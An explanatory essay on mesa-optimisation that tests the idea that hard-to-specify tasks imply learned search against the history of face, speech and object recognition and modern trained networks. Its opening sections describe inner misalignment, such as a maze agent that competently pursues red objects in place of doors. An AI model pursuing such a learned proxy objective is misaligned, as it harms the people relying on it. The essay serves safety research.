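# Perceptual recognition and the inference from hard-to-specify tasks to learned search

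## The inference from hard-to-specify tasks to learned search

Machine learning produces software without anyone writing the rules that turn inputs into outputs. The developers choose a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its weights), and a score that measures how well the network does on a set of examples. A training process gradually adjusts the weights until the score is good enough. The developers then have a network that does the task, but no description of how it does so.

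A trained network may apply a fixed set of learned rules of thumb, or it may search by generating candidate outputs or plans, scoring them against an objective that the network itself represents, and choosing by score. AI safety researchers care about the difference, and some of their arguments concern which tasks push training towards search. Perception is the standard counterexample to one such argument, which holds that if no person can write down how to do a task, a network that does it must be finding its answers by search. Programmers spent decades writing rules for recognising faces, speech and objects, and the rules fell short. Trained networks now recognise all three, apparently without searching.

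### Optimisers, bottle caps and learned optimisation

The definition of an optimiser used in this debate comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system is an optimiser if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its outward behaviour. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which is good at keeping water in a bottle but runs no algorithm. The optimiser is the person who designed the cap by looking through possible tools for one that would hold water.

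Training is an optimiser in this sense. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would improve the score and makes that change. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective. For many models of their time, they expected the base optimiser to do most of the optimisation and produce a network of finely tuned heuristics, partly because developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it.

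Training can also produce a network that runs a search nobody programmed, which is called learned optimisation. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimisation" for this, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and calls the objective inside such a network the mesa-objective. The paper offers evolution as an analogy but warns against relying on it heavily. Evolution selected both plants, which rely on inherited heuristics, and humans, whose brains also plan. The paper also cites experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues and by Duan and colleagues as evidence that recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, can learn optimisation algorithms.

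Some systems are hard to classify as searchers or non-searchers. Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, considers a guided missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world. The missile has an objective and calculates how to reach it, but it probably steers by explicit formulae (Demski says he is unsure about real missiles). If so, it compares no alternatives and does not count as a searcher. The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* treats search as a matter of degree, so a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best one. Its central examples are gradient descent and the route-finding algorithm A*, and its central counterexample is a thermostat. On either account, a sophisticated process need not be a search, since a long and intricate calculation can still consider only one answer.

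### Why a learned objective matters

Nobody writes the mesa-objective directly. Training keeps whatever internal objective happened to produce good scores, which may not be the one the designers had in mind. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, while another possible objective gives 1 for reaching anything red and 0 otherwise. The two are equivalent on the training mazes, so good scores there are not evidence for one over the other.

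Now suppose that the doors are blue and the mazes contain red objects that are not doors. The agent may go to the blue door, as its designers hoped, or it may fail to find its way at all. A third, troubling possibility is that it navigates every maze competently but stops at the red objects. Its skill would then have carried over to the new setting without the intended objective. In the paper, inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

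Behaviour during training does not show whether a network has an internal objective or only a collection of heuristics. Evan Hubinger said in 2021 on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that the two kinds of network can produce the same results in training and then generalise very differently. A researcher who wants to know which kind to expect therefore needs other evidence. It can come from the inside of the network, from the training process, which favours some kinds of solution over others, or from the nature of the task. Hubinger emphasised the training process, while the inference from hard-to-specify tasks to learned search relies on the nature of the task.

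The link between search and danger is an assumption. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. A network that runs no search can also misbehave in unfamiliar conditions, so showing that a network does not search removes only one reason for concern about it.

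### Three senses of "hard to specify"

People call a task hard to specify for at least three reasons, and the reasons have different consequences for training.

For some tasks, nobody can write the steps that lead from the input to a correct output. For example, anyone can check whether a baby is asleep, but no parent can write instructions for getting a crying baby to sleep that work every night. This doesn't prevent training, which requires a way to score results but not written steps for producing them.

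For some tasks, nobody can write a test for whether an output is correct, even though people can judge examples. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a dog, but very few people could write a test for dogs that someone unfamiliar with them could apply. Developers can still train a network by collecting photographs that people have already labelled and scoring the network by its agreement with the labels.

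Some tasks are hard to specify because competent people label the same example differently and no further fact settles the matter. Wedding guests, for example, may disagree about which speech was best even if they all heard every speech correctly. The developers have to decide whose judgements to train on, or how to average them, and the network learns to reproduce that decision. This kind of difficulty affects whether the base objective is the right one, but has no obvious bearing on whether the network will search.

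Recognition tasks typically lack both a procedure and a written criterion, and for these tasks lacking one is nearly the same as lacking the other. If someone wrote a reliable test for whether a label fits a photograph, a programmer could recognise objects by running the test on every label in the dictionary and keeping the one that passed. This program would be a slow search. A written criterion can thus make a search easy to build, which is a first reason to doubt that the *absence* of a specification points towards search.

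### The exchange about court cases and fiction

The inference probably began in a discussion of the 2019 paper, which has a short passage on human modelling. The paper argues that humans often act as optimisers, so a network that reasons about humans will probably have to reason about optimisation, and it could use the same machinery for optimisation of its own. The paper adds that predicting human behaviour might require something similar to human judgement, including internal motives.

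In 2019, Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, criticised this passage on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. He wrote in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies* that it conflated the idea that the network models human judgement as an outside source of information with the idea that the network itself becomes a human-like reasoner with human-like goals. He took the example about motives to express the second idea. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, then asked whether the example assumed that the base objective was to predict human behaviour, and so would not apply to most objectives.

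Mikulik agreed that the argument probably did not apply to most tasks. He thought it was more likely to apply the closer a task came to "something distinctly human", and he found it not implausible for two: judging criminal court cases and writing fiction. He also called the idea "a pretty speculative argument, even for this sequence", meaning the series of posts that republished the paper.

He argued that rulings and stories call for search because of their closeness to human reasoning, not because nobody can specify them. But they are also obvious examples of tasks that nobody can specify, so a reader who remembers the examples and forgets his reason can easily conclude that tasks call for search because they are hard to specify. The inference discussed here is a reconstruction of that mistake, and neither Mikulik nor the 2019 paper asserts it.

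In a neighbouring thread, Mikulik came closer to this inference. He expected simple controllers to suffice for tasks that need very simple policies (a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation), and he expected the need for search to grow as the required policy grew more complicated. He was not sure this matched what people observed, because AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, seemed to do well in fairly complex settings with no explicit search in their design. Demski asked in reply whether an algorithm as complex as the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, counts as search. By the definition used here it does not, because it computes one answer without comparing it with others. Even this exchange was about how complicated a policy is, which differs from how hard it is to specify, since a complicated policy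 can be fully written down, as a tax code is.

### The inference in premises

In its universal form the inference runs:

1. Every trained network that does well at a task which is hard to specify as a procedure runs a search of its own.
2. Task T is hard to specify as a procedure.
3. Network N does well at T after training.
4. Therefore N runs a search of its own.

The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on the general claim at the top. That claim seems appealing because of an unstated assumption that if people cannot write rules for a task, then no set of rules can do it, and the network must work out each case afresh. But what people can put into words does not limit which computations exist. Gradient descent can set millions of weights to values that no programmer could have found or explained.

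A more cautious version replaces "every" with a comparison:

1. Among trained networks that do well at their tasks, those whose tasks are hard to specify as a procedure are more likely to run a search than those whose tasks are easy to specify.
2. Task T is hard to specify as a procedure.
3. Network N does well at T after training.
4. Therefore, if nothing else is known about N, it is more likely to run a search than if T had been easy to specify.

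The inference concerns networks that do well at their tasks. In its universal version, every such network whose task is hard to specify as a procedure runs a search. In its cautious version, these networks are only more likely to run a search than those whose tasks are not hard to specify. The cautious version is useful for deciding which systems to inspect first, but it does not make search probable in absolute terms, because both probabilities could be tiny.

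One network that does a hard-to-specify task without search refutes the universal version of the inference, but the cautious version is harder to refute. Suppose recognition networks make up a share r of the networks with H, none of them search, and a proportion q of the others do. Then P(S | H) = (1 − r)q. If r is 0.4 and q is 0.5, both invented for illustration, P(S | H) is 0.3. Recognition lowers this probability and caps it at 1 − r, but it provides no evidence about q, which covers tasks such as rulings and fiction.

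The comparison also depends on tasks that are easy to specify, and only some of these seem to favor learned search. Hubinger and colleagues use tic-tac-toe as an example of a task that simple rules solve perfectly, so a network can learn it without learning to search. They use chess as an example of a task where a network with no built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like it. But chess is also easy to specify, since its rules are short and programmers can write a procedure for playing it well. The paper's main reasons for expecting learned search are that a system faces diverse situations and that a search procedure can encode a complex policy compactly, and neither reason is about what people can specify.

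### The counterexample

The case from perception has three premises:

1. Recognising faces, speech and objects is hard to specify as a procedure, as decades of inadequate hand-written rules suggest.
2. Trained networks do these tasks well.
3. They do so in one fixed sequence of operations, without running a search.

If all three premises are true, the universal version of the inference is false. Each needs a different kind of evidence. A history of failed attempts is evidence for the first, though it can show only that people did not find good rules. Measured accuracy is evidence for the second. The third is a claim about internal structure, which accurate recognition alone cannot establish under the 2019 definition.

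Hubinger and colleagues had already taken a side on that third premise. Directly after the bottle cap example, they write that image-classifying networks "are not, in general, themselves performing optimization". Perception therefore counts against the reconstructed inference but not against their paper. Their remark is limited evidence, however, because "in general" allows exceptions and they cite no experiment for it. Elsewhere in the paper they say that it would be hard to evaluate whether a given model is a mesa-optimiser, because researchers have limited means of interpreting networks and no general and precise definition of an optimiser. When the host of AXRP asked Hubinger two years later how often trained networks are mesa-optimisers, he said that he had no idea, but guessed that most of the systems then in training were not.

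## Hand-written rules for faces, speech and objects

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used face recognition as an example of knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* treats a line from his book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), "We can know more than we can tell", as the starting point of his argument. In his example, reprinted on the website Knowledge Jump, we can recognise a face we know among a thousand, or even a million, yet we usually cannot tell how we do it. Takeo Kanade, who wrote one of the first programs to identify people from photographs, made the same point in *Picture Processing System by Computer Complex and Recognition of Human Faces* (1973). He called recognising a face one of the most common human experiences, but said it is very difficult to explain how people do it.

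Polanyi's remark is about what people can report of their own perception. Programmers might still have found rules that worked, even if those rules had nothing to do with how people see or hear, and many tried from the 1960s onwards.

### Faces

The first face recognition systems relied on people to locate facial features. Woodrow Bledsoe, of Panoramic Research in Palo Alto, proposed a study of a "simplified face recognition machine" in January 1963. According to the archive notes on Bledsoe's *A Facial Recognition Project Report*, he addressed the proposal to the King-Hurley Research Group, a front organisation for the Central Intelligence Agency. Kanade describes the system that followed, in which an operator marked points on a projected photograph, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, the tip of the nose and the top of the head. The computer then calculated distances and ratios between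 the points and used them to classify the face.

This arrangement could apparently work very well. Peter Hart and others continued the work at the Stanford Research Institute, where the computer consistently outperformed people on the same tasks in tests on more than 2,000 photographs, according to a University of Texas memorial to Bledsoe quoted by History of Information. But if operators were still marking the points, as they had in Bledsoe's earlier system, the computer was only better at comparing lists of numbers.

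Goldstein, Harmon and Lesk (1972), in *Man-Machine Interaction in Human-Face Identification*, also divided the work between a person and a computer. The person looked at a photograph and described its noteworthy features, such as long ears or wide-set eyes, and the computer searched a stored population of 255 faces for those features. Ten or fewer descriptions nearly always narrowed the population to a few percent of its original size.

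Kanade automated the step that people had done in these systems. His program reduced a photograph to a grid of 140 by 208 points in 32 shades of grey and marked the places where brightness changed sharply, which left a rough line drawing. It then usually looked for the top of the head first, then the cheeks, then the nose, mouth and chin, and finally the eyes. It used specific rules for each part. To find the nose, mouth and chin, for example, it laid a vertical strip down the middle of the face, counted the dark points in each row, and compared the peaks with nine standard patterns that Kanade had written down.

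Most of Kanade's photographs came from the 1970 World's Fair in Osaka, where visitors sat in front of a television camera for an attraction called "Computer Physiognomy". His program found every feature in 608 of 670 full faces without glasses or beards. It succeeded on 2 of 77 faces with glasses, and it usually failed at the eyes. Kanade thought these failures were natural, since nobody had taught the program that people may wear glasses. The program also failed on all 27 faces in a group with beards and other complications.

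Kanade then tried to identify 20 people, using two photographs of each, taken a month apart. The program calculated sixteen ratios and angles from the features it had found and looked for the closest match. With all sixteen, it identified 9 or 10 of the 20 people. After Kanade dropped the three least reliable measurements, the best result was 15. He chose these three using the same forty photographs, so the program would probably have done worse on new photographs. Kanade found it difficult to judge from such a limited experiment whether fully automatic identification was feasible.

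Distances between facial features are an unreliable basis for recognition because a photograph flattens the head, so the measured distances change when the head turns. Suppose someone's eyes are 60 millimetres apart, and the tip of the nose is midway between them and 25 millimetres further forward. (These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores perspective.) In a photograph taken from the front, the horizontal distance from the nose to each eye is 30 millimetres. If the head turns by 30 degrees, the distance between the eyes shrinks to 60 × cos 30°, or about 52 millimetres, and the nose shifts from the midpoint by 25 × sin 30°, or 12.5 millimetres. The horizontal distance from the nose is then about 13.5 millimetres to one eye and 38.5 millimetres to the other.

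Ratios of distances correct for how near the camera is, because a nearer or more distant camera changes all the distances in the same proportion. They don't correct for a turn of the head, which changes the horizontal distances but barely changes vertical ones, such as the distance from nose to mouth. A program could undo the effect if it had the angle of the head and the depth of the person's nose, but it would have to work out both from the same photograph.

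Lighting can move the edges that a program finds in a photograph of a face. Kanade noticed that his line drawings placed edges slightly on the darker side of the true boundary, so the sides of the face tended to shift towards the shadow. One photograph had so little contrast around the chin that its outline was missing from the drawing, and he had to scan the picture again with a different beam. In another, the program could not find the side of the face because of several parallel lines near the mouth.

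### Speech

Speech researchers had a more definite target. In 1971 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) started a five-year programme to build systems that could understand connected speech, in which speakers don't pause between words. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reports that the systems had to handle a 1,000-word vocabulary, spoken by many cooperative speakers in a quiet room with a good microphone, and misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences. The grammar could be highly artificial and the task highly constrained.

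Two of the systems, HARPY and Hearsay-II, came from Carnegie-Mellon University and handled document-search requests with the same 1,011-word vocabulary. HARPY misinterpreted 5 percent of its test sentences and was the only system that clearly met the goals. Hearsay-II came close by the end of 1976, with 9 percent, but that test had 23 sentences from one speaker. Two systems from other organisations, HWIM and SDC, misinterpreted 56 and 76 percent, but their grammars allowed many more words at each point in a sentence, so comparing their scores directly with HARPY's would be unfair.

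HARPY did well partly because its designers knew in advance everything a user was allowed to say. They wrote a grammar, a pronunciation guide for each word, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. A separate program took 13 hours to combine these into a network of 15,000 nodes, in which every path from start to finish was the sequence of sounds in a permitted sentence. To recognise a recording, HARPY looked for the path that matched it best.

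Erman and colleagues illustrate this with a toy grammar that allows six sentences. A sentence is either "please help" followed by "me" or "us", or "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". If someone says "could you give me a hand", the program can at best find the closest of the six.

A larger network would have allowed more sentences, but its size and the work needed to build it grew quickly as the language became more complex. Each new kind of knowledge also had to fit the network's format. Hearsay-II had a more flexible design, but its accuracy also depended on restrictions on vocabulary and grammar. In one experiment with 34 utterances, it misunderstood 5.9 to 20.6 percent of them, depending on those restrictions.

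IBM's researchers wanted to rely much less on restrictions of this kind. They turned to statistical models, above all the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a series of hidden states. Each state has certain probabilities of producing particular sounds and of leading to particular next states. People choose the general form of the model, but a training process estimates the probabilities from recordings. For a recording A, the system tries to find the sequence of words W that maximises

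P(A | W) × P(W).

The first factor is the probability of those sounds if someone says those words, and the second is the probability that anyone says the words. A sequence can score low because it fits the sounds badly or because people are unlikely to say it.

The timeline in KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* dates the maximum-likelihood paper by Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer to 1983. Two years later Mercer gave the approach a slogan, "There is no data like more data". In speech recognition, numbers learned from data had begun to replace hand-written rules before today's neural networks arrived. The success of hidden Markov models was a success for learning from data, although people designed the models' structure. Even the ARPA systems HARPY and Hearsay-II were not purely hand-written, since both used about 20 training sentences to adjust to each speaker.

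### Objects

Early programs for recognising objects worked on scenes that contained very little. Lawrence Roberts's program of the early 1960s represented complex shapes as combinations of simple blocks. According to VisionBib's *Model Based Recognition Systems*, the program found edges in the image, joined them into lines, and compared the lines with models of blocks at various sizes and rotations. After recognising a block, it removed that block's lines and continued with the rest.

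In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) set out a more ambitious plan for a group of summer workers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July they would deal with balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, on a plain background, with each face in a single colour or texture. In August they would add objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then move on to tools and cups. The memo contains no results, so it is better evidence of what researchers expected to be manageable than of what went wrong.

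Papert wanted to make it easy to add rules, each with a pattern and an action to take when a region of the image matched it. The memo gives the example of a cylinder. One visible face has a smooth, convex outline, and the other has four sides: a line, a convex curve, another line and a concave curve, with opposite sides parallel.

Rodney Brooks's ACRONYM, from around 1980, used a wider range of shapes. Brooks built his models from generalised cylinders, the solids that a cross-section traces as it moves along an axis, and set limits on their sizes and on how they fitted together. The program worked out how these parts could appear in an image and could recognise categories of object and subcategories within them.

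These models described solid parts, but programs could reliably extract only simple features such as edges from an image. Researchers dealt with much of this gap by removing surface markings and fine detail from the objects, controlling the lighting and keeping clutter out of the scene.

Other researchers gave up general categories and wrote exact models of particular objects. In *Recognition and Localization of Overlapping Parts from Sparse Data*, Grimson and Lozano-Pérez (1985) considered the possible ways of pairing scene measurements with model surfaces. The usual way to organise such pairings is an interpretation tree, in which each level pairs a different scene edge with each model edge in turn. With n scene edges and m model edges there are mⁿ complete pairings, which is 1,679,616 for 8 scene edges and 6 model edges.

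A program can skip most of the possible combinations of matches between scene edges and model edges. If two edges in the scene are 3 centimetres apart, they cannot correspond to two model edges that are 5 centimetres apart, and the program can reject every longer combination that includes that pairing. The method was very effective for isolated objects but less so when other objects partly hid the target, because many of the edges then belonged to something else. It also required an exact model, so a program that could find one particular mug had no rule for recognizing mugs in general.

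### A written rule for "cup"

Suppose one of Papert's summer workers had tried to write a rule for recognizing cups. A reasonable first rule is that a cup is an upright cylinder, open at the top, with a handle on its side. This rule excludes paper cups and any mug with its handle turned away from the camera.

The worker could make the handle optional in the rule for cups, but then flowerpots and open tins of beans would count as cups. A maximum height of 12 centimetres would exclude most flowerpots, but it would also exclude tall travel cups, and the program would have to judge an object's height from a photograph that does not show how far away it is. Some teacups have sloping sides, and a rule that allows for them also accepts soup bowls. From directly above, a cup looks like one circle inside another, and a rule that allows for this view will accept plates as well.

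The patches keep causing errors because other objects share the properties in the rule. If the worker relaxes a condition to include an unusual cup, the rule also accepts other objects that look like it, while a stricter condition excludes some real cups. The patches also affect one another. The worker added the height limit to exclude flowerpots, which became a problem only when the handle became optional, so anyone who changes the handle rule has to reconsider the height limit.

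The terms in the rule, such as "handle" and "open at the top", also need rules of their own, because a camera records only brightness and colour. Depending on the angle, a handle can look like a loop, a bump or a dark line, and so can a shadow. Often the best reason to think that something is a handle is that it is attached to a cup, but the program has to find the handle to decide whether there is a cup. Similarly, many marks in Kanade's line drawings were shaped like eyes, and his program had to use their position in the face to tell which ones were eyes.

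A rule with enough exceptions might still work, even if nobody could write or maintain it.

Slow computers may also have made the rules look worse than they were. Kanade's program took at least a minute per photograph, and Erman and colleagues expected cheaper memory to make larger versions of HARPY's network practical. But a faster computer would not have helped Kanade's program with glasses, because nobody had written a rule for them. The premise that recognition is hard to specify as a procedure therefore has good support if "hard" means hard for people. Skilled programmers met some narrow targets, but they did not find rules that kept working once the speakers, scenes and faces were no longer restricted.

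### Search inside the hand-written programs

Many of these programs ran explicit searches. Erman and colleagues explain that when a system's knowledge is not good enough to produce a solution directly, the basic method is to create a set of candidate solutions and search through it.

When Hearsay-II proposed words from sound alone, it included only about 75 percent of the words spoken. The correct words it did propose ranked between fourth and fifth on average, against about 20 incorrect ones. Taking the top word each time would have produced mostly nonsense, so Hearsay-II kept several possibilities open and used other knowledge, such as grammar, to choose between them. For example, if a listener is unsure whether someone said "till" or "tell" before "Bob", and "rings" or "brings" after it, there are four possible phrases, and the rest of the sentence may show which one makes sense.

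HARPY recognized speech by search in the strict sense, using a method called beam search. It split the recording into short segments and went through them from left to right, keeping a set of promising paths through its network. For each new segment, it extended these paths to the next nodes, scored how well each node matched the sound, and added that score to the path's total. It then dropped every path that was too far behind the best one. Few other paths survived if one was clearly ahead, but if several were close, HARPY kept them until later sounds separated them. It typically had to match only about 3 percent of the nodes in the network.

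Some vision programs also ran searches of this kind. Kanade describes a method by Fischler and Elschlager that represents a face as a set of parts connected by imaginary springs. The program gives each possible arrangement of the parts a penalty, based on how badly each part matches the image and how far the springs stretch, and looks for the arrangement with the lowest penalty. Interpretation trees are searches too, although their main test is whether a combination is geometrically possible.

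Kanade's program is a less clear case. It checked the result of each step and, if the result was unsatisfactory, changed its settings or went back to an earlier step. About 200 of the 608 successes on plain faces needed at least one such recovery. But the program generally accepted the first satisfactory result without comparing it with alternatives, so it searched much less than HARPY.

Training on data did not remove the need for search. A speech recogniser based on hidden Markov models uses probabilities learned from data, but it still searches for the most probable sequence of words with a procedure that programmers wrote.

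People wrote the search in all of these programs, so none of them is an example of learned optimisation. They do make the inference from hard tasks to search easier to understand, because for decades experts often built recognition systems as searches. They did so because they had written models of sentences, faces or objects and had to find the one that best fitted noisy measurements. That reason does not necessarily apply to a system that learns to map the measurements directly to the answer.

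HARPY also shows that preparation can reduce the computation needed for recognition. It did the same task as Hearsay-II with fewer errors and less than half the computation, largely because its knowledge was compiled into one network before anyone spoke. It still searched, and Erman and colleagues think it was accurate partly because this efficiency let it examine more of the possibilities.

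## How trained networks recognise faces, speech and objects

HARPY's designers did much of the work of speech recognition in advance, but their program still had to search when someone spoke. A trained network can do without that step. It takes a photograph or a recording, carries out a fixed series of calculations and produces an answer. Engineers call one run of these calculations a forward pass. They call a network feedforward if its input goes through a fixed number of layers once, with no loop. (A search could in principle take place inside the calculations, which is a separate question.)

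### One forward pass

A photograph reaches the network as a grid of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The first layers usually apply convolutions. A convolution moves a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the results. For a 3×3 filter w and a black-and-white image x, the output at row i and column j is

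y(i, j) = b + Σ w(r, c) × x(i + r, j + c),

where r and c each run from 0 to 2, and b is a constant that training sets along with the weights. In a colour image the filter has nine weights for each colour, so the sum has 27 products.

The filter below responds to vertical edges. The patch beside it is from an imaginary photograph of a pencil line on white paper. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 100 for white.

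```
filter            patch

-1   0   1        90  10  10  90
-1   0   1        90  10  10  90
-1   0   1        90  10  10  90
                  90  10  10  90
```

In the top left position, the filter covers the first three columns. The left column contributes −90 three times, the middle column nothing, and the right column 10 three times, for a total of −240. One step to the right, the total is 3 × (90 − 10), or 240. The rows are all alike, so the filter produces −240 and 240 again one row down. On blank paper it would produce 0 everywhere.

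The next operation is usually a nonlinearity. The most common one replaces every negative number with zero, which leaves 0 and 240 in each row. Without this step, a stack of layers could compute only what a single weighted sum can.

Max pooling then shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest number in each small block, so the four outputs become a single 240. This number shows that brightness rises from left to right somewhere in the patch, but not exactly where. Each pooling step therefore makes the network a little less sensitive to small shifts in edges, such as those that lighting could cause in Kanade's line drawings.

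A programmer could have written the edge filter above, and training often produces similar filters in the first layer. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges, then to combinations of those combinations. Most filters deeper in the network respond to patterns that have no name.

*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) lists every layer of a face recognition network built at Google. The first layer applies 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to a photograph of 220 by 220 pixels, producing 64 grids of 110 by 110 numbers. Ten more convolutional layers and four pooling steps reduce these to 256 grids of 7 by 7. Three final layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn the result into 128 numbers. The network has 140 million weights and performs about 1.6 billion arithmetic operations per photograph, however difficult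 the face is. The convolutional layers contain only about 3 million of the weights but do more than 90 percent of the arithmetic, because they apply each filter at every position in the grid.

Many newer networks use attention instead of convolution or alongside it, but still have a fixed number of layers. They cut the image into patches and describe each patch with a list of numbers. For each patch, the network calculates how relevant every other patch is and mixes in their numbers in proportion. Attention can therefore combine information from opposite corners of the image in a single layer, while a 3×3 filter can combine only neighbouring pixels.

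An object classifier ends with one score for each category. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(j)),

where s(k) is the score for category k and the sum runs over all categories. If the scores for dog, cat and cup are 3, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by the total of 23.8 gives probabilities of 84.4, 11.4 and 4.2 percent, and the program reports a dog.

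### Labelled examples in place of a written rule

Before training, the weights are random and the probabilities are meaningless. Training begins with a photograph that a person has labelled. A common measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In the example above, the error is 0.17 if the label is "dog" and 2.17 if it is "cat".

Suppose the label is "cat". The slope of the error with respect to each score is the probability minus 1 for the correct category, and the probability itself for the others. The slopes are therefore 0.844 for dog, −0.886 for cat and 0.042 for cup. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it lowers the score for dog, raises the score for cat by a similar amount, and barely changes the score for cup. The backpropagation algorithm works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to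 the error. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly, and the process repeats with more photographs.

A network learns from labelled photographs that a cup doesn't need a handle, so nobody has to write a rule about handles. A photograph of a paper cup labelled "cup" pushes the weights towards accepting cups without handles, and a photograph of a flowerpot pushes them away from accepting flowerpots as cups. A programmer who made the handle optional in a hand-written rule had to reconsider the height limit too, whereas gradient descent adjusts all the weights together. People still choose the categories, the photographs and the design of the network, and they still judge what is a cup, but they express that judgement by labelling individual examples.

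### Comparing two faces

A classifier with one output per category does not suit faces, because most of the people a system has to recognise do not appear in its training photographs. Schroff and colleagues instead trained their network to turn each face into 128 numbers, called an embedding, that locate it as a point in a 128-dimensional space. They wanted photographs of the same person to be close together in this space and photographs of different people to be far apart. The network scales every embedding to length 1, so the squared distance between two faces is between 0 and 4.

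Each training example is a triplet, made up of an anchor photograph a, another photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of someone else. If d is the squared distance between two embeddings, the triplet loss is

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2).

The loss is zero only if the photograph of the other person is at least 0.2 further from the anchor than the matching photograph is.

In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers instead of 128. The network maps two photographs of Maria to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph of Tom to (0.96, 0.28). With Maria's first photograph as the anchor, the squared distance to her second is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, and the squared distance to Tom's is 0.16² + 0.32², or 0.128. Tom's is further away, but by less than the required margin of 0.2, so the loss is 0.08 − 0.128 + 0.2, or 0.152. Training therefore adjusts the weights to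 separate Tom's embedding from Maria's. If Tom's photograph later maps to (−0.6, 0.8), its squared distance from the anchor is 2.00 and the loss is zero.

Most random triplets already have zero loss, so the network learns nothing from them. Choosing the hardest ones can make the network collapse early in training and give every face the same embedding. Schroff and colleagues avoided this by choosing strangers who were further from the anchor than the matching photograph, but by less than the margin, like Tom at the start.

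After training, the program compares two photographs using two forward passes and one distance calculation. It accepts the pair as the same person if the distance is below a threshold. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test that uses photographs of public figures, the best threshold was 1.242 in nine of ten rounds. At that threshold, the program would accept Maria's two photographs and reject the final pairing of Maria and Tom.

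FaceNet classified 99.63 percent of the pairs in this test correctly after a face detector had aligned the photographs, and 98.87 percent with a simple crop. DeepFace, which Facebook researchers published a year earlier, had reached 97.35 percent by fitting each face to a three-dimensional model and combining three networks. FaceNet used no three-dimensional model. It also classified every pair correctly with a single threshold in a small demonstration that varied head position and lighting, both of which had caused much trouble for measurements of facial features.

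Face recognition was further from solved than a score of 99.63 percent suggests. On a harder test, Schroff and colleagues set the threshold so that the network accepted only one in a thousand pairs of different people as the same person. Their best network, trained on 100 to 200 million photographs of about 8 million people, accepted 89.4 percent of the pairs that showed the same person. In a separate experiment with a smaller network, increasing the training set from 2.6 million to 26 million photographs raised the acceptance rate from 76.3 to 85.1 percent, but another tenfold increase raised it only to 86.2 percent.

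### Looking a face up in a gallery

Comparing two photographs to decide whether they show the same person is called verification. A passport gate does this when it checks a traveller's face against the photograph in the passport. When the police have a photograph of an unknown person and want a name, they need identification, in which a program compares the photograph with every entry in a gallery of known people.

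Gallery lookup is a search in which the stored identities are the candidates and the distance from the unknown face is the score. The program returns the closest match or several close ones. But programmers wrote this search, and it starts after the network has finished, so the forward pass is the same for a gallery of ten people as for one of ten million. FaceNet uses 128 bytes per face, so 12 million faces fit into about 1.5 gigabytes.

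NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains why identification is harder than verification. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the main public tests of face recognition.) If the person is not in the gallery, the program has to give a low similarity score to every single entry. Suppose that two different people match by mistake with probability f, and that the comparisons are independent. The probability of at least one false match in a gallery of N people is then

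1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

If the false match rate f is one in a million per comparison, the chance of at least one false match in a search is about 1 percent for a gallery of 10,000 people and over 99.99 percent for a gallery of 12 million. Keeping that chance at 1 percent in the larger gallery would require f to be below one in a billion.

A stricter threshold reduces false matches but makes the program miss more people who are in the gallery. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (July 2024) gave a miss rate of 0.15 percent for NEC, one of the top performers in NIST's identification test. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in the same test, with a gallery of 12 million people. This is the vendor's own account, and a ranking does not show how often the winner fails. The verification rankings have also begun to settle. The leaders in March 2026 were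 largely the same as in January, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

### Turning sound into text

Training data for speech recognition usually pair a recording with a human-typed transcript, without marking which part of the audio corresponds to each letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) lets a network learn from such transcripts.

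*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that transcribes speech. Convolutional layers turn the raw sound into a list of numbers about every 20 milliseconds. Attention layers then combine information from across the recording, and a final layer gives every character a probability at each time step. The network computes the probabilities for all time steps in a single forward pass.

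CTC adds a blank to the set of characters for moments when no new letter begins. A program forms the transcript by merging repeated characters and then removing the blanks (Grigoryan, Bataev and colleagues, 2025, *FlexCTC*). If a dash stands for the blank, "t t e – l – l" becomes "tell". Without the blank between them, the two l's would merge, giving "tel".

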